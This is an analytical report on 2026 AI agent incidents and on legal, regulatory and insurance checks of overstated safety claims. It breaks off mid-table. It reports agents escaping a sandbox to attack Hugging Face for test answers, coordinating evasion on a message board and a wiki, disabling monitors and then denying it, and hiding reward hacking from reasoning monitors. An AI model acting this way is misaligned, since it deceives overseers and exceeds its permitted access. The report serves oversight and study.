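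Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers want). That is a fair description of the open connection. But in all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that the system was real and carried on, whereas the research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. A developer has some reason to prefer the operational explanation, because a misconfigured machine is easier to fix than a model. Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent evaluator, which would get all the records.

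### A warning that didn't reach the security team

OpenAI had tested the sandbox that its agents escaped from. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out by combining previously unknown vulnerabilities. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, largely to look for answers to a test. OpenAI had some evidence that the sandbox worked, but its tests were less demanding than what the agents later tried. The published defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had also been tested against weaker attacks than the ones that defeated them.

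OpenAI also missed a warning. In May, agents in training began using an internal system that was only supposed to supply software as a message board. Late that month, one of OpenAI's teams saw some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. On July 4, heavy use by the agents knocked the system out. Security staff opened an incident the next day, fixed the weaknesses they knew of and rebuilt the system, and OpenAI resumed its tests. The leaders handling the response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. By July 8 the agents had rebuilt the message board and were back on the internet.

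This is the clearest public example at an AI company of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. One team had information another team needed, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests anyone hid it. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some early signals. Vaughan's warning about hindsight also applies, because OpenAI doesn't say how many other strange episodes its staff saw in May that came to nothing.

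OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. They covered many of its largest training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had improved the monitor using lessons from this incident, so it would probably do worse on an incident nobody has studied yet.

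An alert is also only useful if somebody acts on it. OpenAI has since told the people who respond to its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Tests with the safeguards off

Developers have good reason to turn off some safeguards when measuring what a model can do, because a filter that blocks the model's attempts would hide its abilities. But isolation must then prevent harm that those safeguards would otherwise have helped prevent. Anthropic acknowledges that such tests are safe only if the company contains them properly, and says its ordinary safeguards would have blocked what its models did.

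Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, have suggested that missing safeguards are a wider problem. Gioino (2026) reports on their September 29 briefing in Washington in the Fortune article *'We can't trust them completely'*. Chan said that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". According to Fortune's summary, this had happened many times. Chan said that running models with "cyber safeguards off" was potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents, but he didn't name one.

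The companies' admissions about their own tests support Chan's general point. But Chan gave no figures, so the statement is an informed opinion about how common the practice is. Chan and Manning were well placed to judge, since they had just written a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders.

Chan also said that the test results labs publish before a release may not reflect how the labs have been using the model. A buyer could read that a developer uses several layers of protection and assume that those layers protect everyone, when some exist only in the product.

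The evidence is more encouraging for people who buy the product. OpenAI repeated the relevant test after the incident and found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without these safeguards.

### Who found the incidents, and when

| Incident | When it began | When the company understood what had happened | When outsiders learned of its role | What brought it to light |
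|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's break-ins at three organizations | April | July 24 | July 27 | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 10 | July 20 | July 21 | Hugging Face announced an attack on July 16, and OpenAI got a security alert on July 19 |
| Breach of an Australian Medicare portal | June 19 | August 12 at the latest | September 10 | OpenAI searched its records |
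| Messages on a German wiki | Mid-May | Weeks before the public did | Early September | Outside researchers found the messages |

Most of the affected organizations don't seem to have noticed the break-ins. The two that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected them, and the Australian agency that runs the Medicare portal heard about the breach by email. A company that took the absence of complaints as a sign that its safeguards worked would have been misled.

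The Medicare case is unusually well documented because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent got into a statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

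OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach, which it found in a review of "billions" of training and test runs. This was a failure of detection, and an honest company with poor monitoring would have been just as slow. OpenAI then took at least 29 more days to tell the agency, which is harder to explain. It may have needed the time to work out what had happened, but it also had a commercial reason not to hurry. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports the government's anger at the delay.

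The government was slow too. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff there first saw the message about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it for nine days. The government's delay doesn't excuse OpenAI, but it shows that bad news can move slowly even through an organization that has no product to protect.

The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that two outside researchers found 15,000 edits to the wiki by OpenAI agents, which had used the site to exchange messages about getting around restrictions. OpenAI already knew about this and had chosen not to disclose it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said this was because the case was similar to ones it had already shared. But disclosing another similar incident would still have shown outsiders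 that the problem was more common than they thought.

OpenAI was soon developing a new framework for reporting incidents and published the first reports under it in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By October 16, the company's disclosure page listed 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

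Some of the 19 cases involved safeguards that were themselves AI systems. In one, an agent got around a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, and the model grading its work marked some of the responses correct. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has pointed out that if the scoring program fails to detect an agent's cheating, the agent still gets its reward, so training makes it more likely to cheat again. In a case from October, an automated grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own findings.

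On October 20, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened its monitoring during ordinary coding work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent, told earlier not to send messages while searching a chat history, took this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. The other removed a monitor while moving a program to a new system, then told the user it hadn't. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off.

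OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not consider these incidents among its most severe. They still matter to anyone who relies on monitoring, because requiring a monitor for every agent doesn't guarantee that every agent has one. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for software developers, also warns that the monitoring it offers them can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

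OpenAI disclosed these two cases within 17 days, while many of the earlier ones took months. It has extended its monitoring since July, so it may be finding problems faster. But an October incident that takes two months to find would still be unknown on October 20, so the most recent incidents on any such list will always seem to have been disclosed quickly.

### A better score and worse behavior at Google

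During training, models sometimes learn shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in that reasoning over the run.

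The model's behavior had got worse, though anyone who judged it by those words would have thought it had improved a great deal. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the other results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Solutions with the characteristics of hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

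Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that this number rose at the same rate as the number of suspicious solutions.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it didn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these assumptions, the number of unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled. Counting only the ones the model mentioned would suggest a 10% improvement.

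In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the hacking words stayed at about the same level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The misleading figure came from a small run that didn't contribute to any product, and Google found and published the problem, so there is no sign that the figure made anyone overconfident. Google cited the result as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

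The finding is especially relevant to OpenAI, which now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's own evaluations of Astra, a newer model, found a substantial decline in how much its reasoning could reveal about misbehavior. If Astra sets off fewer alarms than its predecessor, it could be behaving better, or its reasoning could be revealing less. OpenAI would have to examine the model's actions as well as its written reasoning to tell the difference.

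### Why incidents are hard to count

Incident reports rarely include the number of times a safeguard worked. Anthropic did better than most by reporting that 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed led to a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. But it didn't say how many of those runs had an open internet connection. If only 600 did, the break-in rate when isolation failed would be 1%, which is much more worrying.

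OpenAI's 19 cases are a small selection from a much larger number. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. That number isn't a count of safeguard failures either, because many of the episodes were failed attempts, some came from tests designed to provoke bad behavior, and most are not known to have harmed anyone (Brinsa, 2026, *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*).

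Incident reviews can also miss things. Chan described the AI tools that investigators used on the agents' records as "super, super unreliable". IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies later said their incidents had gone further than they first disclosed, so it is risky to judge an incident by its first announcement.

Companies that look for incidents and publish them will also seem worse than companies that don't. Suppose two developers each have 50 incidents. One detects 60% of its incidents and publishes 60% of those, so the public hears about 18. The other detects 10% and publishes 10% of those, so the public will probably hear about one or none.

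Real collections of incidents are similarly lopsided. Of the 24 publicly sourced incidents in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards (its published safety reports on its models) and three from OpenAI. This doesn't mean that Anthropic causes seven times as many incidents as OpenAI, or that developers missing from the list have none. Unless every developer has to report incidents on the same terms, a buyer who compares counts will tend to favor whichever company discloses least.

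Even a detailed report may not establish the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools the agent was using. The public usually gets a summary written by the company involved. The Hugging Face case is better documented than most, because METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their own investigation on the same day as OpenAI's report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still found things that OpenAI had not disclosed.

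### Incentives or ordinary mistakes?

A failure isn't evidence of bad incentives if a careful organization with nothing to sell could easily have made the same mistake. Anthropic's open connection looks like such a mistake. Nobody gained from it, and a misunderstanding between two companies is an ordinary way for a safeguard to fail. The vulnerabilities in OpenAI's sandbox and the design of the test were also engineering problems. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the attack, which suggests that many agents turned to cheating because they were stuck.

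Incentives more plausibly explain where the companies had looked. Anthropic had records of the April break-ins for about three months but searched them only after a rival's disclosure. A company gains little commercially from looking for failures that no customer has noticed. Once Anthropic looked, however, it stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day, began notifying the affected organizations within four days and published its account within a week. A company determined to hide its failures wouldn't act this way, although disclosing after a rival probably made the admission less embarrassing.

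OpenAI's decision not to monitor these tests could be another example. Monitoring uses computing power, and the company says it is now spending significantly more on it. But OpenAI doesn't say that cost was the reason, and its staff may have skipped monitoring because they were too confident that the sandbox was enough.

The best evidence that an incentive had an effect is OpenAI's silence about the German wiki. The company knew what had happened and decided not to tell the public when it was already under pressure over Hugging Face. The incentive affected what outsiders could learn, but even here nothing suggests that it made OpenAI's own staff overconfident. The later part of the Medicare delay could have a similar explanation, but a slow investigation would look the same from outside.

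Internal documents could settle some of this. If OpenAI's engineers asked for monitoring on the tests and managers refused because of the cost or a deadline, that would be strong evidence that commercial pressure caused the gap. If nobody thought to ask, it would look more like an oversight. The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in September that it was investigating both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, so it might obtain such records.

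## Do courts, regulators and insurers correct exaggerated safety claims?

No US law seems to specify how many jailbreaks a chatbot's filter must stop, but a company can break the law by advertising a number it can't support. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "deceptive" business practices, and the states have similar laws. A claim can be deceptive because it misleads people or because the company lacked good evidence when it made the claim.

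The requirement to have evidence resembles the test for inflated confidence because neither depends on whether the claim turns out to be true. A vendor that guesses its filter stops 99% of attacks has made an unsupported claim even if the guess is right. Regulators only have to prove that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them, not that a particular buyer believed it. A successful case may therefore show very little about how confident buyers were.

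### Error rates advertised to hospitals

Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sells software that summarizes patients' records for doctors and nurses. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement after an investigation found that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate".

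To support a claim of such a low rate, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations, by the same arithmetic that applied to the 720 attacks on Claude Code. At five minutes each, that is more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. Pieces could have used software to look for errors instead, but the result would then depend on how many errors the software missed.

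The rate also means little unless readers know whether it applies to whole summaries or individual statements. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate applied to summaries, at most about 54 would have contained a severe hallucination. If it applied to statements, and each summary had 50, there could have been about 2,700 severe hallucinations.

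Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, 2024), but Pieces, a clinical generative AI company, paid nothing in its settlement with the Texas Attorney General. For five years, whenever the company advertises a metric, it must disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it (Orrick, *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement*, 2024). It can hire an independent auditor instead (Fox, *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*).

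These requirements are sensible, because a hospital can't judge an error rate without knowing what counts as an error. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its rate accurately, and no court decided who was right. Hospitals that followed the case had good reason to trust the company's rate less, but the settlement didn't produce a corrected one.

### Weapons scanners sold to schools

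Evolv sells AI-powered walk-through scanners used at the entrances to schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024, the FTC accused it of falsely advertising that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labor costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials made the scanner more sensitive, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. In 2023, Evolv introduced a setting meant to catch more knives, but acknowledged that it would still miss some.

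Keller (2025), in *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies*, describes a 2021 test at a soccer stadium in which Evolv's scanners missed two small handguns and caught knives only 58% of the time. Keller also says the FTC accused Evolv of cutting a 52-page test report to 25 pages and leaving out concerns about missed weapons, but the FTC's announcement doesn't mention this accusation.

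Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The court order in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars the company from making claims about its scanners' performance without "competent and reliable evidence", meaning objective tests or studies by qualified people using methods their profession accepts. Evolv paid no refunds. The FTC had sued under a statute that doesn't allow them, according to a 2021 Supreme Court ruling.

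The order also gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts. Evolv had to email them a letter, with wording set by the order, telling them that the FTC considered some of Evolv's marketing misleading. This was an unusually direct attempt to correct buyers' beliefs. But the letter didn't specify which claims were misleading or how often the scanners missed knives. Some of the schools had also signed their contracts 32 months earlier. Evolv didn't have to send the letter to stadiums or hospitals.

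Schools couldn't cancel if they had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, or if they had bought 15 or more. The exclusions make sense if those schools had relied on their own experience instead of the advertising. However, a school learns much more from a trial about false alarms than about missed weapons. False alarms happen every day, but few students bring a knife to school in any given month, and staff rarely hear about one that the scanner misses. Unless somebody carried test weapons through, a school could be just as overconfident after the trial as before it.

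The FTC's commissioners disagreed about what remedies the agency could seek. Melissa Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but opposed the right to cancel. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, thought it was a close question whether the order was the kind of injunction the statute allows.

An investigation may not stop buyers from signing contracts. Government Technology reported that Baltimore's public schools agreed to a four-year, $5.46 million contract with Evolv in 2024, while the FTC was still investigating the company. The contract was too recent for the schools to cancel under the FTC's order. The schools may not have known about the investigation, or may have decided that Evolv's scanners were worth having even if they missed some weapons.

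### The FTC investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2026, the FTC continued its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic by sending each company a legal demand for documents. An agency spokesperson confirmed the demands, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). They were more than 50 pages long and, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026), covered marketing materials as well as safety incidents and safeguards.

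The request for marketing materials could be important because, with both sets of documents, the FTC could compare what a company told its customers in a given month with what its engineers knew at the time. Outside researchers have never been able to make that comparison.

On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said individuals at other AI companies had received demands too. An investigation doesn't establish wrongdoing, and the FTC doesn't appear to have accused either company of breaking the law since then. An investigation is also weak evidence about safeguards, because agencies choose their targets for many reasons. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably face disproportionate government scrutiny (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

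### State lawsuits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, write that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The eight states used the same lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages, so the suits are not independent judgments that OpenAI misled people.

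The states cite an unusually wide range of supposed reassurances, including OpenAI's original nonprofit status, a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and the app's age rating of 12+ or 13+. A court can check the pledge fairly easily by comparing it with how much computing power the company used for that research. It would have much more trouble deciding whether a nonprofit's name on a website led a parent to believe that ChatGPT was safe for a teenager.

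OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. According to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, it also said it wanted policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the alleged harms might date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. That would make the suits a poor guide to the current product, though it wouldn't excuse earlier false claims. The watchdog group Common Sense Media says some of the new version's protections don't work as intended.

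California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16 over the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, so this suit is more directly about safeguards. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public with repeated assurances that it monitored its models and tested them in secure sandboxes. OpenAI has disclosed that its monitors didn't cover the tests in which the agents escaped. The court will have to decide whether the company's earlier statements implied that they did.

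California also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which roughly means endangering the public. That charge doesn't depend on what OpenAI advertised, so the state could win it even if every statement about monitoring was accurate.

California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, whereas the company's public page listed 19 cases of misbehavior in mid-October. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI hid anything, because the two numbers may use different definitions and the complaint's figure may include newer incidents. OpenAI replied that it has improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). All of these suits contain allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on any of them yet.

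### What vendors promise in their contracts

A vendor that believes its advertised safety claims could offer a warranty, a contractual promise to pay if the claims prove false. Software contracts often disclaim most warranties and cap the vendor's liability, commonly at about a year's fees. The standard terms that OpenAI and Anthropic offered business customers in 2025 did the same. Both companies also offered an indemnity, a promise to cover certain costs if a customer was sued over some types of copyright claims, but neither promised that its safeguards would stop any particular share of attacks. Large customers may negotiate better terms, but those contracts are rarely public.

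When a contract caps liability, a vendor's willingness to sign it is weaker evidence that the vendor trusts its filter. Suppose a product costs $100,000 a year, liability is capped at that amount, and a failed filter would cost the buyer $5 million. A vendor that puts the chance of failure at 1% a year expects to pay out $1,000, and one that puts it at 10% expects to pay $10,000. Both can easily afford to sign, so the buyer can't tell from their willingness which one trusts its filter. Without the cap, they would expect to pay $50,000 and $500,000, and the second would expect to lose money on the deal.

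A vendor that trusts its safeguard may still refuse to offer an uncapped warranty, because a single $5 million claim could bankrupt a small company even if its filter is excellent. The buyer also affects the outcome, for instance by giving an agent access to systems it doesn't need, and a buyer with full protection has less reason to be careful. Vendors have more control over copyright problems that arise from training data, which may be part of why they are willing to cover those.

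A narrower promise avoids most of these difficulties. The vendor could agree to refund the fee if an independent retest finds that more than 2% of a specified set of attacks get through. The vendor's potential loss is limited, the buyer's carelessness doesn't affect the result, and a vendor that expects to fail the retest has a good reason not to sign.

### What an insurer's price reveals

An insurer that covers a safeguard's failures loses money if it trusts the safeguard too much, so it has a better reason to be accurate than a certifier paid by the vendor. Some insurers would rather not take the risk. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Other insurers see a business opportunity, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched in 2025 that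 set out to audit AI agents against its own standard and insure the ones that pass.

A safety certificate could be more informative if the company that issues it also insures the product, provided that company loses money when it passes a weak product. The benefit shrinks if the policy pays very little or excludes the most likely failures. A startup that issues certificates and needs customers may also be tempted to pass almost everyone and hope that claims stay low for a few years.

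Prices are hard to interpret too. If a policy that pays $1 million costs $30,000 a year, a buyer might conclude that the insurer puts the chance of a claim at 3% or less. But a policy that excludes prompt injection could be cheap even if the product had no defense against it, and a policy on a sound but new product could be expensive because the insurer has no past claims to go on.

An insurer may also refuse to cover a good safeguard because its customers could all have losses at the same time. Suppose it has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $10 million. If the customers all rely on the same model and one flaw would affect them all, the insurer will usually pay nothing, but in one year out of 100 it will owe $1 billion. The average loss is the same in both cases, but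 only the first is easy to insure. This concern is realistic because nearly all the products in the *AI Agent Index* ran on three families of models.

Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, saying that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Insurance may therefore be a better check on confidence in ordinary safeguards, such as those that stop a chatbot from giving customers wrong refunds, than on confidence in safeguards against the dangers that worry AI researchers most.

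### Do lenders penalize exaggeration?

If investors noticed exaggerated safety claims, companies that made them might pay more to raise money. Nobody seems to have tested this, but there is evidence on companies that exaggerate their use of AI. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines companies listed in mainland China from 2015 to 2024. It classes a company as AI washing if the company wrote much more about AI than its AI patents would predict. It then looks at what happened after China's 2021 Five-Year Plan made AI a national priority, which gave lenders more reason to check such claims.

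After the plan, borrowing costs for the AI-washing companies rose by 0.125 percentage points relative to other companies, or $12,500 a year on a debt of $10 million. The average borrowing cost in the sample was 1.69%. The AI-washing companies had borrowed more cheaply than others before the plan, and the increase removed most of this benefit of exaggerating. On average they still paid less than other companies, but the remaining difference was too small to rule out chance.

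Patents are an imperfect measure of honesty, because a company can rely heavily on AI it has bought without patenting anything. Xu and colleagues found that the companies they classed as AI washing were more likely to break regulations later, which suggests the measure detects some real dishonesty. They also argue that lenders responded to better information and not to government punishment, because regulatory action didn't raise these companies' costs more than others'. That supports their explanation, but the study could have missed a real effect if few companies were punished.

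The comparison with safety claims is loose. Chinese lenders could check a company's patents in public records, yet they charged exaggerators less until a national plan drew their attention to AI. Lenders have no public record of the attacks a filter missed, so they would probably be slower to notice an exaggerated block rate.

### Does liability make companies say less?

Punishing exaggeration can lead companies to disclose less, as Lyon and Maxwell found in their model of greenwashing. The Pieces settlement creates this incentive. It requires the company to explain its metrics only if it advertises them, so the company could avoid the requirement by replacing its error rate with the words "highly accurate". US courts usually treat vague praise as "puffery" that no reasonable buyer relies on. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer "industry-leading protection" to "blocks 97% of known attacks",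 even if the number is correct. Buyers lose useful information when a vendor withdraws an accurate number, though not when it withdraws one it made up.

Companies may also become reluctant to report incidents after seeing the October lawsuits cite OpenAI's own admissions about the attack on Hugging Face. The lawsuits didn't immediately stop OpenAI from disclosing incidents, since six days after the eight states sued, it disclosed the two cases of agents weakening its monitoring. But California accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators detailed information about its incidents. Both could be true if the company is willing to publish its own accounts but not to hand over its records.

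Liability can also make companies say too much. Investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus. A company that warns about everything protects itself from such lawsuits, but doesn't tell buyers which safeguards to worry about. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about risks to anyone but shareholders. The filing does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues after a close reading that the company plays down the danger, and that such filings are mostly repetitive boilerplate.

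One response is a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Suppose publishing an honest block rate would earn a vendor an extra $200,000, but would also create a 5% chance that a worse result in a later test leads to a lawsuit costing $5 million. The expected cost of the lawsuit is $250,000, so the vendor doesn't publish. If a safe harbor cut the chance of a lawsuit to 1%, the expected cost would fall to $50,000 and the vendor would publish.

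US courts already apply a similar idea to repairs. A plaintiff generally can't use a company's later safety improvements to prove that it was negligent before, partly because companies might otherwise put off making them.

A safe harbor could protect a vendor that described its test fully, committed in advance to publishing the result and corrected the figure when it learned of a problem. The vendor would still be liable for inventing a number or hiding a bad one. If the safe harbor covered any claim with enough warnings attached, vendors would just write longer warnings. Covering any company with a testing policy would repeat what Lauren Edelman found in discrimination law, where judges came to treat having a procedure as evidence that it worked.

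A safe harbor could also stop people harmed by a failed safeguard from suing over a claim they relied on. To limit this problem, it could protect companies only from penalties for the statement itself and leave them liable for the harm. Companies would then still have a reason to improve the safeguard, as in Burnat and Davidson's model. There seems to be no evidence yet on whether either kind of protection would make AI companies more forthcoming.

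## Which disclosure rules would bring buyers' beliefs closer to the facts?

Requiring vendors to disclose more about their safeguards helps buyers only if buyers draw the right conclusions, including from what vendors leave out. In experiments many people don't, contrary to a well-known argument in economics that buyers will. Their mistakes are a useful guide to what a disclosure rule should require.

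### What buyers make of silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why a seller might be unable to hide a bad product by keeping quiet. Suppose five vendors sell filters that block 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of attacks. Each vendor knows its own rate and can prove it at no cost, and none can lie. If they all kept quiet, buyers would expect 70% from each, so the vendors at 80% and 90% would publish. Buyers would then work out that the remaining filters average 60%, so the vendor at 70% would publish too. That would leave an average of 55%, so the vendor at 60% would publish, and buyers would know that the last silent vendor has the worst filter.

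Economists call this unraveling. If it worked reliably, the law would only need to punish lies, because buyers' suspicion would push vendors to disclose everything else. It fails if some vendors have no result to publish, as in Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwashing, or if buyers aren't suspicious enough.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a simple game to test how suspicious people are of withheld information. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a second player or hid it. The second player earned more for an accurate guess, and the first earned more when the guess was high. First players tended to show high numbers and hide low ones, but many second players still guessed too high when the number was hidden. On average, first players had predicted this accurately, so hiding a low number was a sensible choice.

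The players were too trusting when they didn't get repeated feedback on their guesses. People who buy AI filters usually don't get that feedback either, because nobody tells them about the attacks the filters missed.

Trusting buyers do little harm to the market as a whole unless there are many of them. Suppose some buyers expect 70% from any silent vendor, whatever other vendors publish. These buyers overrate the worst filter by 20 points. If more than half of buyers think this way, the vendor at 60% will also stop publishing, because buyers will on average expect more than 60% from a silent vendor.

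A column on VoxEU, an economics site, concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". A simpler remedy is a form with fields that vendors can't leave blank. But the form has to accept "not tested" as an answer, so a vendor that suspects its filter is weak may avoid the test. Vendors with bad filters will be overrepresented among those that write "not tested", so buyers should treat that answer as a mildly bad sign. For the most serious threats, a rule should require both the test and the disclosure.

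### Admitting who paid

A buyer would also want to know who paid for a test. But *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In the experiment, people guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly, with help from advisers who could look at it closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guessers didn't know about this incentive and about $24 if they did. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

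Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, considered two reasons why advisers may exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers may expect listeners to discount what they say, and they may feel that the warning entitles them to be biased. An AI vendor that prints "we paid for this test" could similarly feel free to choose a flattering test.

Researchers disagree about how far this result applies outside the laboratory. Some experiments found that feedback, penalties or social norms reduced the harm. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending an earlier result, but the point fits AI safety testing, where most bias is probably unintentional. In *Keeping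 a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Vendors should still say who paid, because a buyer who knows this can look for a second opinion. In the 2011 experiments, showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side was a more effective remedy. A disclosure rule could likewise require an independent result next to the vendor's own.

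### Experiments with AI labels

Few experiments have looked at disclosures about AI. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) surveyed 302 people and found that a certification label increased their trust in an AI system and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The study didn't vary whether the system deserved the trust, so it can't show whether labels make people better calibrated or raise trust in good and bad systems equally, which wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

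Erlei and colleagues ran an experiment on markets with hidden AI "lemons". They varied how many of the systems were bad and how much participants learned about each one, then compared participants' choices with those of a perfectly rational buyer. Even partial disclosure helped people make better decisions. A simulated market can't show what happens when real vendors choose their own tests, but the result is a reason to think a short disclosure form with a few reliable facts would be worth having.

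### Rewriting "blocks 99% of attacks"

The invented filter blocked 9,900 of 10,000 harmful prompts, but only 35 of the 100 that testers wrote to beat it. "Blocks 99% of attacks" accurately describes the first result. The form below describes the same filter, with a few more invented details. Its upper bounds are at the 95% level, like the one for the zero failures in 720 attacks on Claude Code.

| Field | The vendor's entry |
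|---|---|
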